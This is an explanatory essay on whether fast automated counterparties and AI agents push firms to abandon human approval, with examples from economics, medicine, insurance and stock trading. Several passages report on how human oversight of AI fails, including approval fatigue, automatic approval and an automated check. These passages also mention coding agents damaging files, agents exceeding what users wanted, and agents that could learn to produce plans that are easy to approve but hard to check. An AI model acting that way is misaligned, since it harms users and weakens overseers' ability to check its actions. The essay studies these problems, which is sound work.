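# Does dealing with machine-speed counterparties force people to give up human approval?

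## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Many firms require a person to approve a price, a purchase order or a large payment before it takes effect. Software increasingly makes the other party's decision in these transactions. AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model to take a series of actions towards a goal, such as finding and paying for something, are likely to make such decisions in more kinds of business. Some researchers and officials expect that firms dealing with such software will have to stop requiring a person to approve each decision, because a person takes minutes or hours to decide what the software can decide in seconds.

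Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing software asks two suppliers for a price on 5,000 steel brackets at ten in the morning. One supplier's software replies in four seconds. The other's calculates a price just as quickly, but a sales manager must approve every large quote. The manager is in a meeting, so the quote goes out at eleven. Whether the delay matters depends on how the buyer's software chooses a supplier. If it orders from the first supplier to quote below a price ceiling, and the four-second quote qualifies, the slower supplier loses the order however good its price is. If it collects quotes until evening, the delay does no harm, and the manager may have caught a mistyped steel price that would have made the firm sell at a loss.

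A counterparty is the person, firm or program on the other side of a transaction, so the buyer and supplier are each other's counterparties. Latency is the time between receiving a message and answering it. The sales manager is a human checkpoint, meaning the transaction stops until a person approves, changes or rejects it. The manager might have spent three minutes of the hour's latency reading the quote, which sat in a queue for the rest.

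*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) sets out three standard terms for a person's role when a military machine operates. With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for a person. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in. Scharre and Horowitz add that calling a machine autonomous means little until one says for which task, and the same applies to a firm. The bracket supplier could let software quote standard parts under supervision and still send unusual credit terms to a manager. In trade, if a quote binds the supplier as soon as the buyer accepts it, a person on the loop can stop later bad quotes but can't withdraw one the buyer has already accepted.

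### The argument in steps

The claim that fast counterparties force firms to give up human approval has four steps.

1. Counterparties automate, and begin to work at machine speed, that is, faster than a person could read and judge the matter.
2. The delay from human review, harmless while everybody was slow, starts to cost deals.
3. Rivals that have dropped review win those deals.
4. The remaining firms drop review too, or lose so much business that they cease to matter.

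None of these follows automatically from the one before. A counterparty that can answer in seconds may be willing to wait a day for a reply, as the patient bracket buyer was. A rival that answers first still needs an acceptable price and a reputation for delivering, and its unreviewed mistakes must cost it less than the extra deals bring in. Firms copy a rival only if they know why they lost. The slower bracket supplier learns that the order went elsewhere, but it may well blame its price rather than its speed.

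Hardly anyone would dispute that human approval has become impractical for some decisions in some markets. The contested claim is that competition will force businesses in general to give it up, even if they would prefer to keep it, and even for decisions where a reviewer catches errors.

### Three pressures that are easy to confuse

A firm might stop requiring human approval because the counterparty is fast, because there are too many messages for people to read, or because its rivals have automated. Much of the writing on the subject treats these pressures as the same, though they have different causes and remedies.

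When the counterparty is fast, the time to act runs out before a person could finish reading, so hiring more reviewers does not help. The clearest example is air and missile defense. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems for attacks that leave a person too little time to respond. These systems can run under human supervision without waiting for approval.

Volume is a different problem from speed. If the bracket supplier receives 20,000 requests a day and has a full day to answer each, no counterparty is hurrying it, but just reading the quotes, at three minutes each, would occupy 125 people working eight-hour days. The firm could in principle hire them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, include oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among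 the failures to expect when AI agents deal with one another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a related warning that as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, people can no longer approve each one. In that case the volume comes from the firm's own agent, and it would arise even if every counterparty were a person working at human speed.

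Finally, automated rivals can threaten human approval even when messages are few and the counterparty is in no hurry. A supplier without reviewers has lower costs and can quote a lower price. If a buyer collects quotes until evening, a supplier can spend an extra hour getting a sales manager's approval without the buyer noticing, but the buyer will notice if the manager's salary is included in the price.

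In its strict form, the claim is that fast counterparties force firms to give up human approval, and that competition from rivals then spreads the change from one firm to the next. Firms also face pressure from having too much to review and from rivals whose automation lowers their costs, but evidence of either does not establish the claim. These pressures have different remedies. A rule giving every supplier a day to reply would remove the pressure from fast counterparties but not the other two. Hiring more reviewers would help with volume but widen the cost gap with automated rivals.

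### From the battlefield to the market

Military writers discussed the problem long before AI agents could make purchases. *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (Adams, 2001) appeared in the US Army War College's quarterly. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first US military policy on autonomous weapons, brought the idea to a wider public in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). The article describes faster reaction as a military advantage as old as Sun Tzu, and reports that Chinese military academics had speculated about a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves faster than human decisions. It also compares combat to stock markets, where algorithms trade in microseconds and have caused sudden crashes.

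Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, used to ask how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions, but made them faster. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre answered that militaries might have to speed up just to keep pace, even if they were uncomfortable doing so. This argument is stronger than the usual case for automation because it doesn't require the machine to make better decisions than the person it replaces.

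Scharre did not present this as settled. He said that armies can choose how they use the technology and that human judgment remains valuable, above all in keeping a crisis from escalating. Automated air defenses have existed since at least the 1980s, but armed forces have not widely used their automatic modes in conflicts. The analogy with trade is also limited, because an attacker gains by leaving the defender no time to respond, while a buyer usually benefits from giving sellers time, since more quotes tend to mean a better price.

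In March 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published the best-known account of the commercial version, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch (2021) imagines software that recommends more profitable business decisions and then takes over the work of managers. Companies that hold back from automating fall behind. The most automated ones gain "faster turnaround times, deal bandwidth, and creativity of negotiations", and trade more and more with one another. As their dealings speed up, waiting for banks run by people wastes time, so the companies move to digital currencies. In another version, some banks automate, and the companies take their business to those banks instead.

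The banks in the story fit the claim exactly, because they lose customers when those customers speed up. The companies began to automate to raise profits, and only later gained from being fast. Critch argued more broadly that it hardly matters who automates first. If competition rewards faster production, some firm will take each step, so persuading a single company to hold out changes little. The post supports this with invented scenarios that end in human extinction. They show that the mechanism is coherent, but not how strong it is. Critch also cites policy research finding that competition has sometimes raised safety standards and that its effects are likely to vary by industry.

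Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, centers the argument of *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* on competition. Hendrycks expects firms to delegate to AI systems because they are cheaper, more efficient and more reliable than people, and expects companies and countries that resist to be "outcompeted". In the paper's account of how review ends, people check the outputs carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the firm removes the check to save effort. For example, a company whose AI has produced successful advertisements for a year stops writing detailed instructions and just asks for a new campaign. No counterparty is waiting for an answer in this example. The company drops the check because it seems to have stopped finding anything, and would do so even if all its customers were slow.

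Elsewhere in the paper, Hendrycks notes that microprocessors run at least a million times faster than neurons, so one second for a person would correspond to 11 days for a machine. He concludes that coming out ahead in a high-stakes negotiation with such a mind would be "near impossible". But this ratio compares hardware components, so it is very little help in estimating how long an AI agent takes to settle a supply contract, or in determining whether the person negotiating with it has to answer within the same second.

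Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the broadest statement of the claim in a more recent paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They write that companies that keep strict human oversight would probably suffer a significant competitive disadvantage, possibly to the point of becoming uncompetitive. They describe AI labor as too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee, which combines the problems of speed and volume. That distinction may not matter much for their subject, the gradual loss of human influence over the whole economy, but it does matter for a firm deciding whether to keep its sales manager. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects directly to *Gradual Disempowerment*, criticizing such scenarios for assuming that technology advances unhindered when it develops inside a society that can obstruct or redirect it.

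### A central banker's version

In *Agents of change*, a speech to the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that existing regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it is "unlikely to be realistic" to keep a human in the loop every time an agent acts (Breeden, 2026). She also suggested that more sophisticated arrangements for governance and accountability might be needed.

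Breeden's sentence is about approving all agent actions, which leaves room for people to approve some. It is also a forecast. Breeden said that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and that shoppers and merchants were mainly using agents for recommendations, with people still carrying out the transactions. Breeden did not say that competition from firms without reviewers would drive the change. Breeden expected finance to become more autonomous and to operate at greater scale and speed, but did not separate these three changes.

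The examples in the speech differ in how much the counterparty's speed matters. It plainly matters in trading, where agents that react alike to the same trigger could amplify a market shock. In shopping, Breeden imagines telling an agent to book a holiday or refill the fridge. A grocer has little reason to mind if the customer takes until evening to confirm the order. If approval disappears from the weekly shop, the customer's preference for not being asked will be a likelier cause than the grocer's software. Breeden's practical questions for regulators were accordingly about consent and liability: how users authorize an agent securely, especially for several transactions at once, and who pays when one of them turns out to be wrong.

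### What would count against the claim

The most direct evidence against the claim would be a market in which some sellers answer at once, others send every offer to a person for approval, and buyers keep using both. A maker of custom turbine parts that keeps its customers despite taking a week to quote isn't evidence against the claim if all its rivals take a week too.

Firms that dropped review for other reasons would weaken the claim, even though they seem to confirm it. One such reason is the long run without errors that Hendrycks describes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give another: extended use of AI wears down the skills people need to oversee it, so a reviewer may still be in place but no longer be much of a check. Third, a firm that bought an agent to save staff time has a motive to remove approvals before any counterparty has hurried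 it. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of certain systems, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find its approach ill suited to systems meant to operate largely without people. Some removals are also deliberate policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

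Telling these causes apart requires knowing what happened to particular deals. If counterparty speed is responsible, a firm's records should show approved offers arriving after the buyer had closed, and firms with fast counterparties should drop human review earlier than similar firms with slow ones. Deals lost on price would suggest that cheaper rivals were the cause. A growing backlog of unread quotes, with no missed deadlines, would suggest that volume was.

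Rules that slow everyone down are harder to count as evidence for or against the claim. If a marketplace makes all sellers wait until noon before any quote takes effect, the bracket supplier can keep its manager's approval and lose nothing. This would show that people are not forced to give up approval, although the need for a rule might be a sign that the pressure is real. Much depends on who can make the rule. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organization governs every agent, shared environments in which several organizations accept common rules, and open settings with no central authority. A firm can set the pace alone only in the first, and in an open setting no central authority can set it for everyone. Even a government's authority may not reach far enough. In the version of Critch's story where the banks automate, some countries relax their rules to attract automated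 companies, and the stricter ones have to follow or lose significance.

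## When does a human check cost more than it saves?

Firms that drop human review can't drive out firms that keep it unless dropping it raises profits. A reviewer costs money and slows the firm down, but stops some of its mistakes. Whether review is worth the cost depends on a few quantities that a firm could in principle measure.

### The break-even condition

The bracket supplier's software prices most quotes correctly, but now and then it works from a wrong steel price. Let

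- w₀ be the chance that a quote wins the order without review, and w₁ the chance with review, which is lower if some buyers won't wait;
- V be the profit on a correctly priced order;
- e be the error rate, the share of quotes that contain an error;
- L be the loss if the firm wins an order on a mistaken quote;
- k be the catch rate, the share of real errors that the reviewer notices and stops;
- c be the cost of reviewing one quote.

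Without review, each order the firm wins brings in V minus an average loss of eL. With review, only the errors that the reviewer misses do any damage, so each order brings in V − e(1 − k)L. But the firm pays c for every quote, including the ones that come to nothing. Review therefore pays if

w₁(V − e(1 − k)L) − c > w₀(V − eL)

If delay loses no orders, w₁ equals w₀ and most of this cancels. Review then pays when w₀ekL exceeds c, meaning the reviewer prevents more in losses than the reading costs. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, applies a simpler version to a person or program checking an AI draft that contains nine financial figures. Looking up a figure takes 3 minutes, and an error that escapes wastes 10 hours. Checking all nine takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average once the chance of an error in the draft exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%.

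In an invented example, a correct order earns a supplier $40 and an error costs it $1,000. Errors occur in 2% of quotes, and a reviewer catches 60% of them at a cost of $2 a quote. Review therefore cuts the expected cost of errors from $20 to $8 an order. An unreviewed quote wins 30% of the time, so without review the supplier earns 0.30 × ($40 − $20), or $6.00 a quote. If buyers wait for the review and the chance of winning stays at 30%, the supplier earns 0.30 × ($40 − $8) − $2, or $7.60. If the delay cuts that chance to 12%, it earns only 0.12 × ($40 − $8) − $2, or $1.84. The table repeats the calculation for other losses.

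| Loss per error | No review | Review, patient buyers (30% win) | Review, impatient buyers (12% win) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $9.00 | $8.80 | $2.32 |
| $1,000 | $6.00 | $7.60 | $1.84 |
| $1,825 | $1.05 | $5.62 | $1.05 |
| $2,500 | −$3.00 | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| $3,500 | −$9.00 | $1.60 | −$0.56 |

With impatient buyers, review pays again once an error costs more than about $1,825. When mistakes are that expensive, avoiding them is worth losing some orders to faster rivals. But if an error costs more than about $2,900, the reviewed quotes lose money too, and the supplier would do best not to quote to impatient buyers at all.

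A large order does not by itself make review worthwhile, because the size of a possible loss matters only relative to the profit. If the order is ten times bigger, with $400 of profit and a $10,000 loss from an error, the supplier with impatient buyers earns $60 a quote without review and $36.40 with it. The $2 of reading time is now trivial, but each order lost to delay is worth ten times as much. At the original figures, review stops paying once delay cuts the supplier's chance of winning from 30% to below 25%, a loss of more than one order in six.

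The condition probably undervalues review because it assumes that mistaken quotes are no more likely to win than correct ones. A quote based on too low a steel price will itself be too low, which makes it more likely to win. Errors of this kind would therefore be more common among the supplier's orders than among its quotes, and catching them would be worth more than the formula implies.

American negligence law uses a similar comparison, the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies this formula to the supervision of AI. The court counts harm to other people, but a firm making its own calculation counts only the losses it bears, so it may drop a check that was well worth having for everyone else.

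### Reviewing only the risky cases

A firm can have a person review only the riskiest quotes. Suppose the supplier's software can pick out the fifth of quotes most likely to be wrong, perhaps those with unusual materials or credit terms, and that these contain half of all the errors. The other four fifths go out at once and earn an average of $8.25 each. The flagged quotes go to the manager, win only 12% of the time because of the delay, and earn an average of $0.40 each, but they would lose $3.00 each if sent out unread. The overall average is $6.68 a quote, compared with $6.00 for reviewing nothing and $1.84 for reviewing everything, even with a crude screen that misses half the errors.

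Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, work out where the line between reading and not reading should fall. They assume that each further minute of review removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk, so early reading is the most productive. The first moments of review then reduce the expected loss at a rate equal to the reviewer's skill, times the risk that the draft is wrong, times the loss from an error that escapes. Review is worth starting only if this exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time. Rearranged, the rule is to read a draft only if its risk is above

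θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost of reviewer time, κ the reviewer's skill and K the loss from an escaped error. Costlier errors lower the threshold and bring more drafts under review, which is the protective effect of high stakes again, now applied case by case.

Whether people should review cases that an AI has not flagged depends on which errors the AI can detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI screening of cases in the main US food-assistance program. Even when the simulated AI found every error of the types it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the study's target. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised that number to 27, because the AI never flagged some types of error and only people reading unflagged cases could find them.

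### How volume turns into delay

A firm with too much to read answers late, even if each item takes only a few minutes. Suppose its sales manager spends an average of 3 minutes on a quote and so can handle 20 an hour. If quotes arrive at random and reading times vary as the simplest queueing model assumes, the average time from a quote's arrival to the manager's decision is one hour divided by the difference between hourly capacity and hourly arrivals. At 10 arrivals an hour, the average is 6 minutes. At 18, it is 30 minutes, of which reading takes 3. One more quote an hour doubles the average to 60 minutes. Above 20, the manager falls further behind every hour.

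A second reviewer would cut the hour to about 4 minutes. But two reviewers sharing 19 quotes an hour would be idle more than half the time, and the supplier would have to pay them for it. The example's $2 a quote works out to $40 an hour for a fully busy reviewer, so paying two reviewers that wage would raise the cost of review to about $4.20 a quote. The supplier would then earn about $5.40 with review, less than the $6.00 it makes without. Prompt human review requires people with time to spare, so a demand for speed can make a checkpoint too expensive to be worth keeping even when no order arrives late.

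An easier way for reviewers to keep up is to read less carefully, but they then catch fewer errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get less time for each application after a promotion. Once promoted, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

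Bartolucci and Vivo show that approving drafts unread can be a rational choice as well as a lapse. In their model, time spent on one draft delays every other item in the queue, so the more congested the queue, the riskier a draft must be before it is worth reading. In one of their illustrations, risky drafts became more common and the reviewer's threshold for reading rose from a risk of about 11% to about 33%, so a draft with a 25% chance of being wrong, which the reviewer would have read before, went through unread. Busy periods and difficult cases often coincide, for instance at the end of a financial quarter, so reviewers are likely to check less when checking would help most.

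Their model also includes the time spent fixing errors that the check misses. In another illustration, a person takes an hour to do a task by hand and half an hour to check an AI draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the check misses and someone has to fix later. The average human time per task falls to 51 minutes. But until arrivals reach about three quarters of what the team could handle by hand, tasks wait longer than they would under manual work, because the occasional long repair delays every task behind it.

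### How many errors do reviewers catch?

The 60% catch rate in the example was a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. With patient buyers and the other figures unchanged, review saves more than it costs only if the reviewer catches more than a third of the errors. In several experiments, reviewers caught about a third or less.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Much of the evidence comes from medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers,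 and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors.

The largest test of approval prompts comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they took to be an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits what the industry calls approval fatigue,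 in which people who have approved many prompts stop paying attention to what they are approving.

If the reviewer caught 13.6% of errors, the bracket supplier would earn about $4.80 a quote with review and $6.00 without it, even if every buyer waited for the review. Higher stakes justify a check only if the reviewer catches enough of the errors. At this catch rate, an error would have to cost about $2,450 before the reviewer was worth paying, and at that level the supplier would lose money on its quotes with or without review.

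The 13.6% figure can't be applied directly to sales managers, because the testers had no files of their own at risk and a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) is harder to judge than a price. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing human approval with auto mode, in which software decides whether a command may run. These factors are less likely to explain the decline over a session, since they applied to early and late prompts alike.

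Anthropic's figures on ordinary use are weaker evidence, though people quote them more often. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the company's figure was 97%. These figures don't measure how often users catch harmful commands. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, so they were clearly willing to refuse some requests. But a plan is easier to understand than a command, and people may reject one because they prefer another approach.

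Some users stop reviewing what an agent does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, since approving a short command to run a script also approves whatever the script contains. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article, cites Anthropic data showing that new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Anthropic described this increase as accumulating trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may instead come from habit,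 fatigue or pressure to deliver.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the survey cannot show how many errors got through. It does suggest that warning people about the danger is not enough.

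Mitchell and colleagues connect the loss of reviewers' skills to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an "irony of automation": the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operators are for its rare failures. They add that developers may train agents on users' approvals. A tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly, so this training could produce agents whose plans are easier to approve and harder to check. They infer this risk from how such training works and have not measured it.

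In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It did less well in an earlier test on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which an agent exceeded what its user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If a program catches more errors than a tired person, costs less, and works faster, a company has reason to replace its human reviewer whether or not its counterparties need quick responses.

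### One second per claim

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, kept its human reviewers but eliminated most of their review work. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, citing internal documents, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

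Laws and regulations in many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In Cigna's PxDx system, an algorithm flagged treatments that did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records, and one said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. ProPublica did not report how many denials were wrong, but doctors who never open a patient's file can't notice that it contradicts the denial, so they must have caught almost none of the errors. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to describe the doctors as rejecting claims without examining them.

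Cigna's denials closely fit the break-even condition. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. That was more than Cigna would save by denying a cheap claim, so it paid those claims unread. PxDx cut the cost of a denial to almost nothing. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would let it deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim.

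A wrongful denial also cost Cigna very little. The company expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and the rest would pay the bill themselves. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test, and an outside doctor ruled in his favor seven months after the test. The stakes were high for patients, but Cigna bore hardly any of the loss, so it had little reason to preserve the human check.

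The patients had already received their treatment and were waiting to hear who would pay for it, so Cigna was not dealing with fast counterparties. Volume and cost made human approval a formality there, and the case does not support the claim that fast counterparties do so.

Cigna doctors who read the files could find mistakes. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Debby Day, a medical director at the company for nearly 15 years, noticed that a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the error, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. She said that managers told her to work faster and put her on a performance improvement plan.

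The courts have not yet decided whether PxDx was lawful. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a proposed class action proceed, as Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reported. The schedule in the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) puts the trial in November 2027.

### Can firms raise the catch rate?

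Low catch rates partly result from how firms arrange the work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether debt-collection cases met the requirements for a court to rule against a defendant who had not responded. An AI assistant that pointed them to the relevant passages raised their accuracy by 6% and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than 25%. They made 62% fewer errors on one requirement, the balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt. The assistant therefore raised k and lowered c in the break-even condition.

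How much effort it takes to disagree also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Many approval screens discourage correction in the same way, because approving takes one click while rejecting means explaining what should happen instead. Asking for approval less often also saves attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists approving a whole plan instead of each step as one way to interrupt users less. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people do engage with questions of that size.

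Of the many other remedies Mitchell and colleagues collect, the planted error, or "canary", may be the most useful to a firm applying the break-even condition. If a manager slips ten wrong quotes into the week's pile and the reviewer stops six, the firm has a rough estimate of k, which is otherwise hard to measure. The firm can also respond to a missed canary by giving the reviewer a break, a different task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers between tasks, having them do some of the work without AI to keep up their skills, and making sure that the person who approves a decision does not profit from its approval.

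They also propose that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested people who had done this, and the figures are much lower than in the mammogram study. Members of the public dropped their own identification for the AI's wrong one 9.0% of the time, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so 3.9% of the time. The two studies' tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the gap between the public and the cadets at least shows that automation bias varies between groups.

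Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could misuse the results, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in the middle of a plan. Wu and colleagues cite Claude Code data that give the objection some support. Experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have changed how they supervise, from approving each step to monitoring the overall task, more than they lost interest in supervising.

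Most of these remedies take time or money. Rotation and canaries add to the cost of each review, and having the reviewer price a quote before seeing the software's figure adds to the delay. A firm with patient buyers can often accept that. With impatient buyers, the supplier in the example would earn only $2.80 a quote even if the reviewer caught every error at the same $2 cost and with the same delay. That is less than half the $6.00 it makes with no review.

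## How did fast trading remove people from stock market decisions?

When the bracket supplier waited for its manager, it won fewer orders from impatient buyers but still won some. On an electronic stock exchange, a firm that stops to ask a person loses almost every trade that depends on speed. Stock trading is probably the strongest case for the claim that fast counterparties force people out of decisions, so it matters which of its features caused this and whether other businesses share them.

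### How a posted price goes out of date

A market maker is a firm that offers both to buy and to sell a stock, and earns the spread, which is the difference between its two prices. Suppose it offers to buy up to 1,000 shares at $19.99 and to sell up to 1,000 at $20.01. If it buys shares from one investor and sells them to another, it makes two cents per share, or one cent per share for each of the two trades.

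News then raises the stock's value to $20.05, which makes the offer to sell at $20.01 four cents too cheap. The market maker sends a message to cancel it, while other traders send orders to buy. The exchange processes these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buy order for all 1,000 shares arrives first, the market maker loses $40 to the buyer and needs 4,000 shares of ordinary trading to earn it back. The cancellation fails even if it arrives only ten microseconds (millionths of a second) after that order. A person who takes two seconds to read the headline is far too late to cancel, because two seconds is 200,000 times as long.

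Fast traders can profit by trading at out-of-date prices before whoever posted them can update them. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage. The sniper needs no private information and often reacts only to a price change in another market. For example, when the main US stock-index future moves in Chicago, the posted prices of related funds around the world go out of date together. A human reviewer would have little to judge in such a case, because the right response is obvious to everyone and the only uncertainty is whose order will arrive first.

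Market makers can cover these losses by widening the spread. In the example, if one share in five goes to a sniper, the one cent earned on each of the other four exactly offsets the four-cent loss. If snipers take three shares in ten, the market maker has to quote 1.5 cents either side of $20 to break even, and ordinary investors pay the difference. Market makers can instead buy faster equipment. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm has to invest in speed to avoid being sniped, but when they all do so, competition eliminates the gains and every firm has still paid for the equipment.

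### What the races look like

These races were hard to measure because an order that arrives too late doesn't change the list of posted prices, so ordinary trading records omit it. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this with the London Stock Exchange's complete message data, which include failed orders and failed cancellations. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages for the 350 largest listed UK companies over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015.

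In the study, a race meant that at least two participants tried to act on the same stock at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Their messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first, which in practice meant within 500 microseconds and usually much less. An average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, they would have come that close together fewer than four times a day.

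The winner of a race most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The margins were so small that random variation in how long the exchange's computers took to pass messages on let the second message to arrive win about 4% of races. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the average FTSE 100 stock's trading day but accounted for about a fifth of the trading volume.

Six firms accounted for over 80% of both wins and losses in the races. A winning order was worth only about £2 on average, and in about 20% of races the winner had lost money one second later. Still, Aquilina and colleagues put the total at stake at about £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks on one exchange, and their alternative assumptions give anything from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

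The fastest firms had not taken all the business. Participants outside the top six had posted 58% of the offers, by value, that traders hit in races, though they did only about 20% of the hitting. In the paper's model, slower firms can stay in business because they need the same spread as fast ones. A fast market maker could afford a narrower spread because it sometimes cancels in time, but by defending its own price it gives up the chance to snipe someone else's, and it wants compensation for that. The two effects fully offset each other. However, most of these slower participants were probably still using software far faster than a person, and a price left up for two seconds can go much further out of date than one left up for a millisecond.

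Investors who take their time lose very little. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost other trading about 0.53 basis points, or 53 cents on a $10,000 trade. They also estimate that the cost of trading immediately would fall by 17% if races disappeared. That saving would be significant for a large investor, but the extra cost is too small to make a pension fund give up a committee that spends a month deciding whether to buy a stock.

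### From the trading floor to software

People had mostly stopped matching buyers and sellers before trading races shrank to microseconds. At the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a specialist used to run the trading in each stock, bringing buyers and sellers together and trading for their own firm when one side was missing. Brokers gathered around the specialist in person. One broker told Fortune in *A day in the quiet life of a NYSE floor trader* (2013) that he could see supply and demand by walking into the crowd, which helped him decide how aggressively to handle an order.

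For decades the exchange's members, who owned it, controlled how far automation went. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, they favored new technology as long as it left existing arrangements alone. They welcomed automated trade reporting in 1966, and the improvements of the 1970s all protected the specialist's position. But they had no such control over rival trading venues.

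In October 2006, the New York Stock Exchange began letting customers choose between a person on the floor and a purely electronic trade, at first for two stocks (Scott, 2006, *Will NYSE traders leave the floor?*). The following April, the bank UBS cut 23 of its 30 floor staff, according to WatersTechnology's *UBS Cuts NYSE Floor Staff*. Most were administrators, but the cuts also included nine of the bank's 16 floor brokers. The exchange then replaced specialists with "designated market makers". Euromoney's *Exchanges: Death of the specialist* explains that the old rules restricted specialists largely to keeping trading fair and orderly, which put them at a disadvantage to outside traders without that restriction. The new market makers have to keep quoting prices, and their software does most of the quoting.

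*NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reported that the number of people working on the floor had fallen from 3,000 to about 1,500 in a decade. The exchange's share of trades had fallen from more than three quarters to a third in roughly four years. By 2013, Fortune counted 700 traders on the floor, which had shrunk from five rooms to three, though this count may not cover the same jobs.

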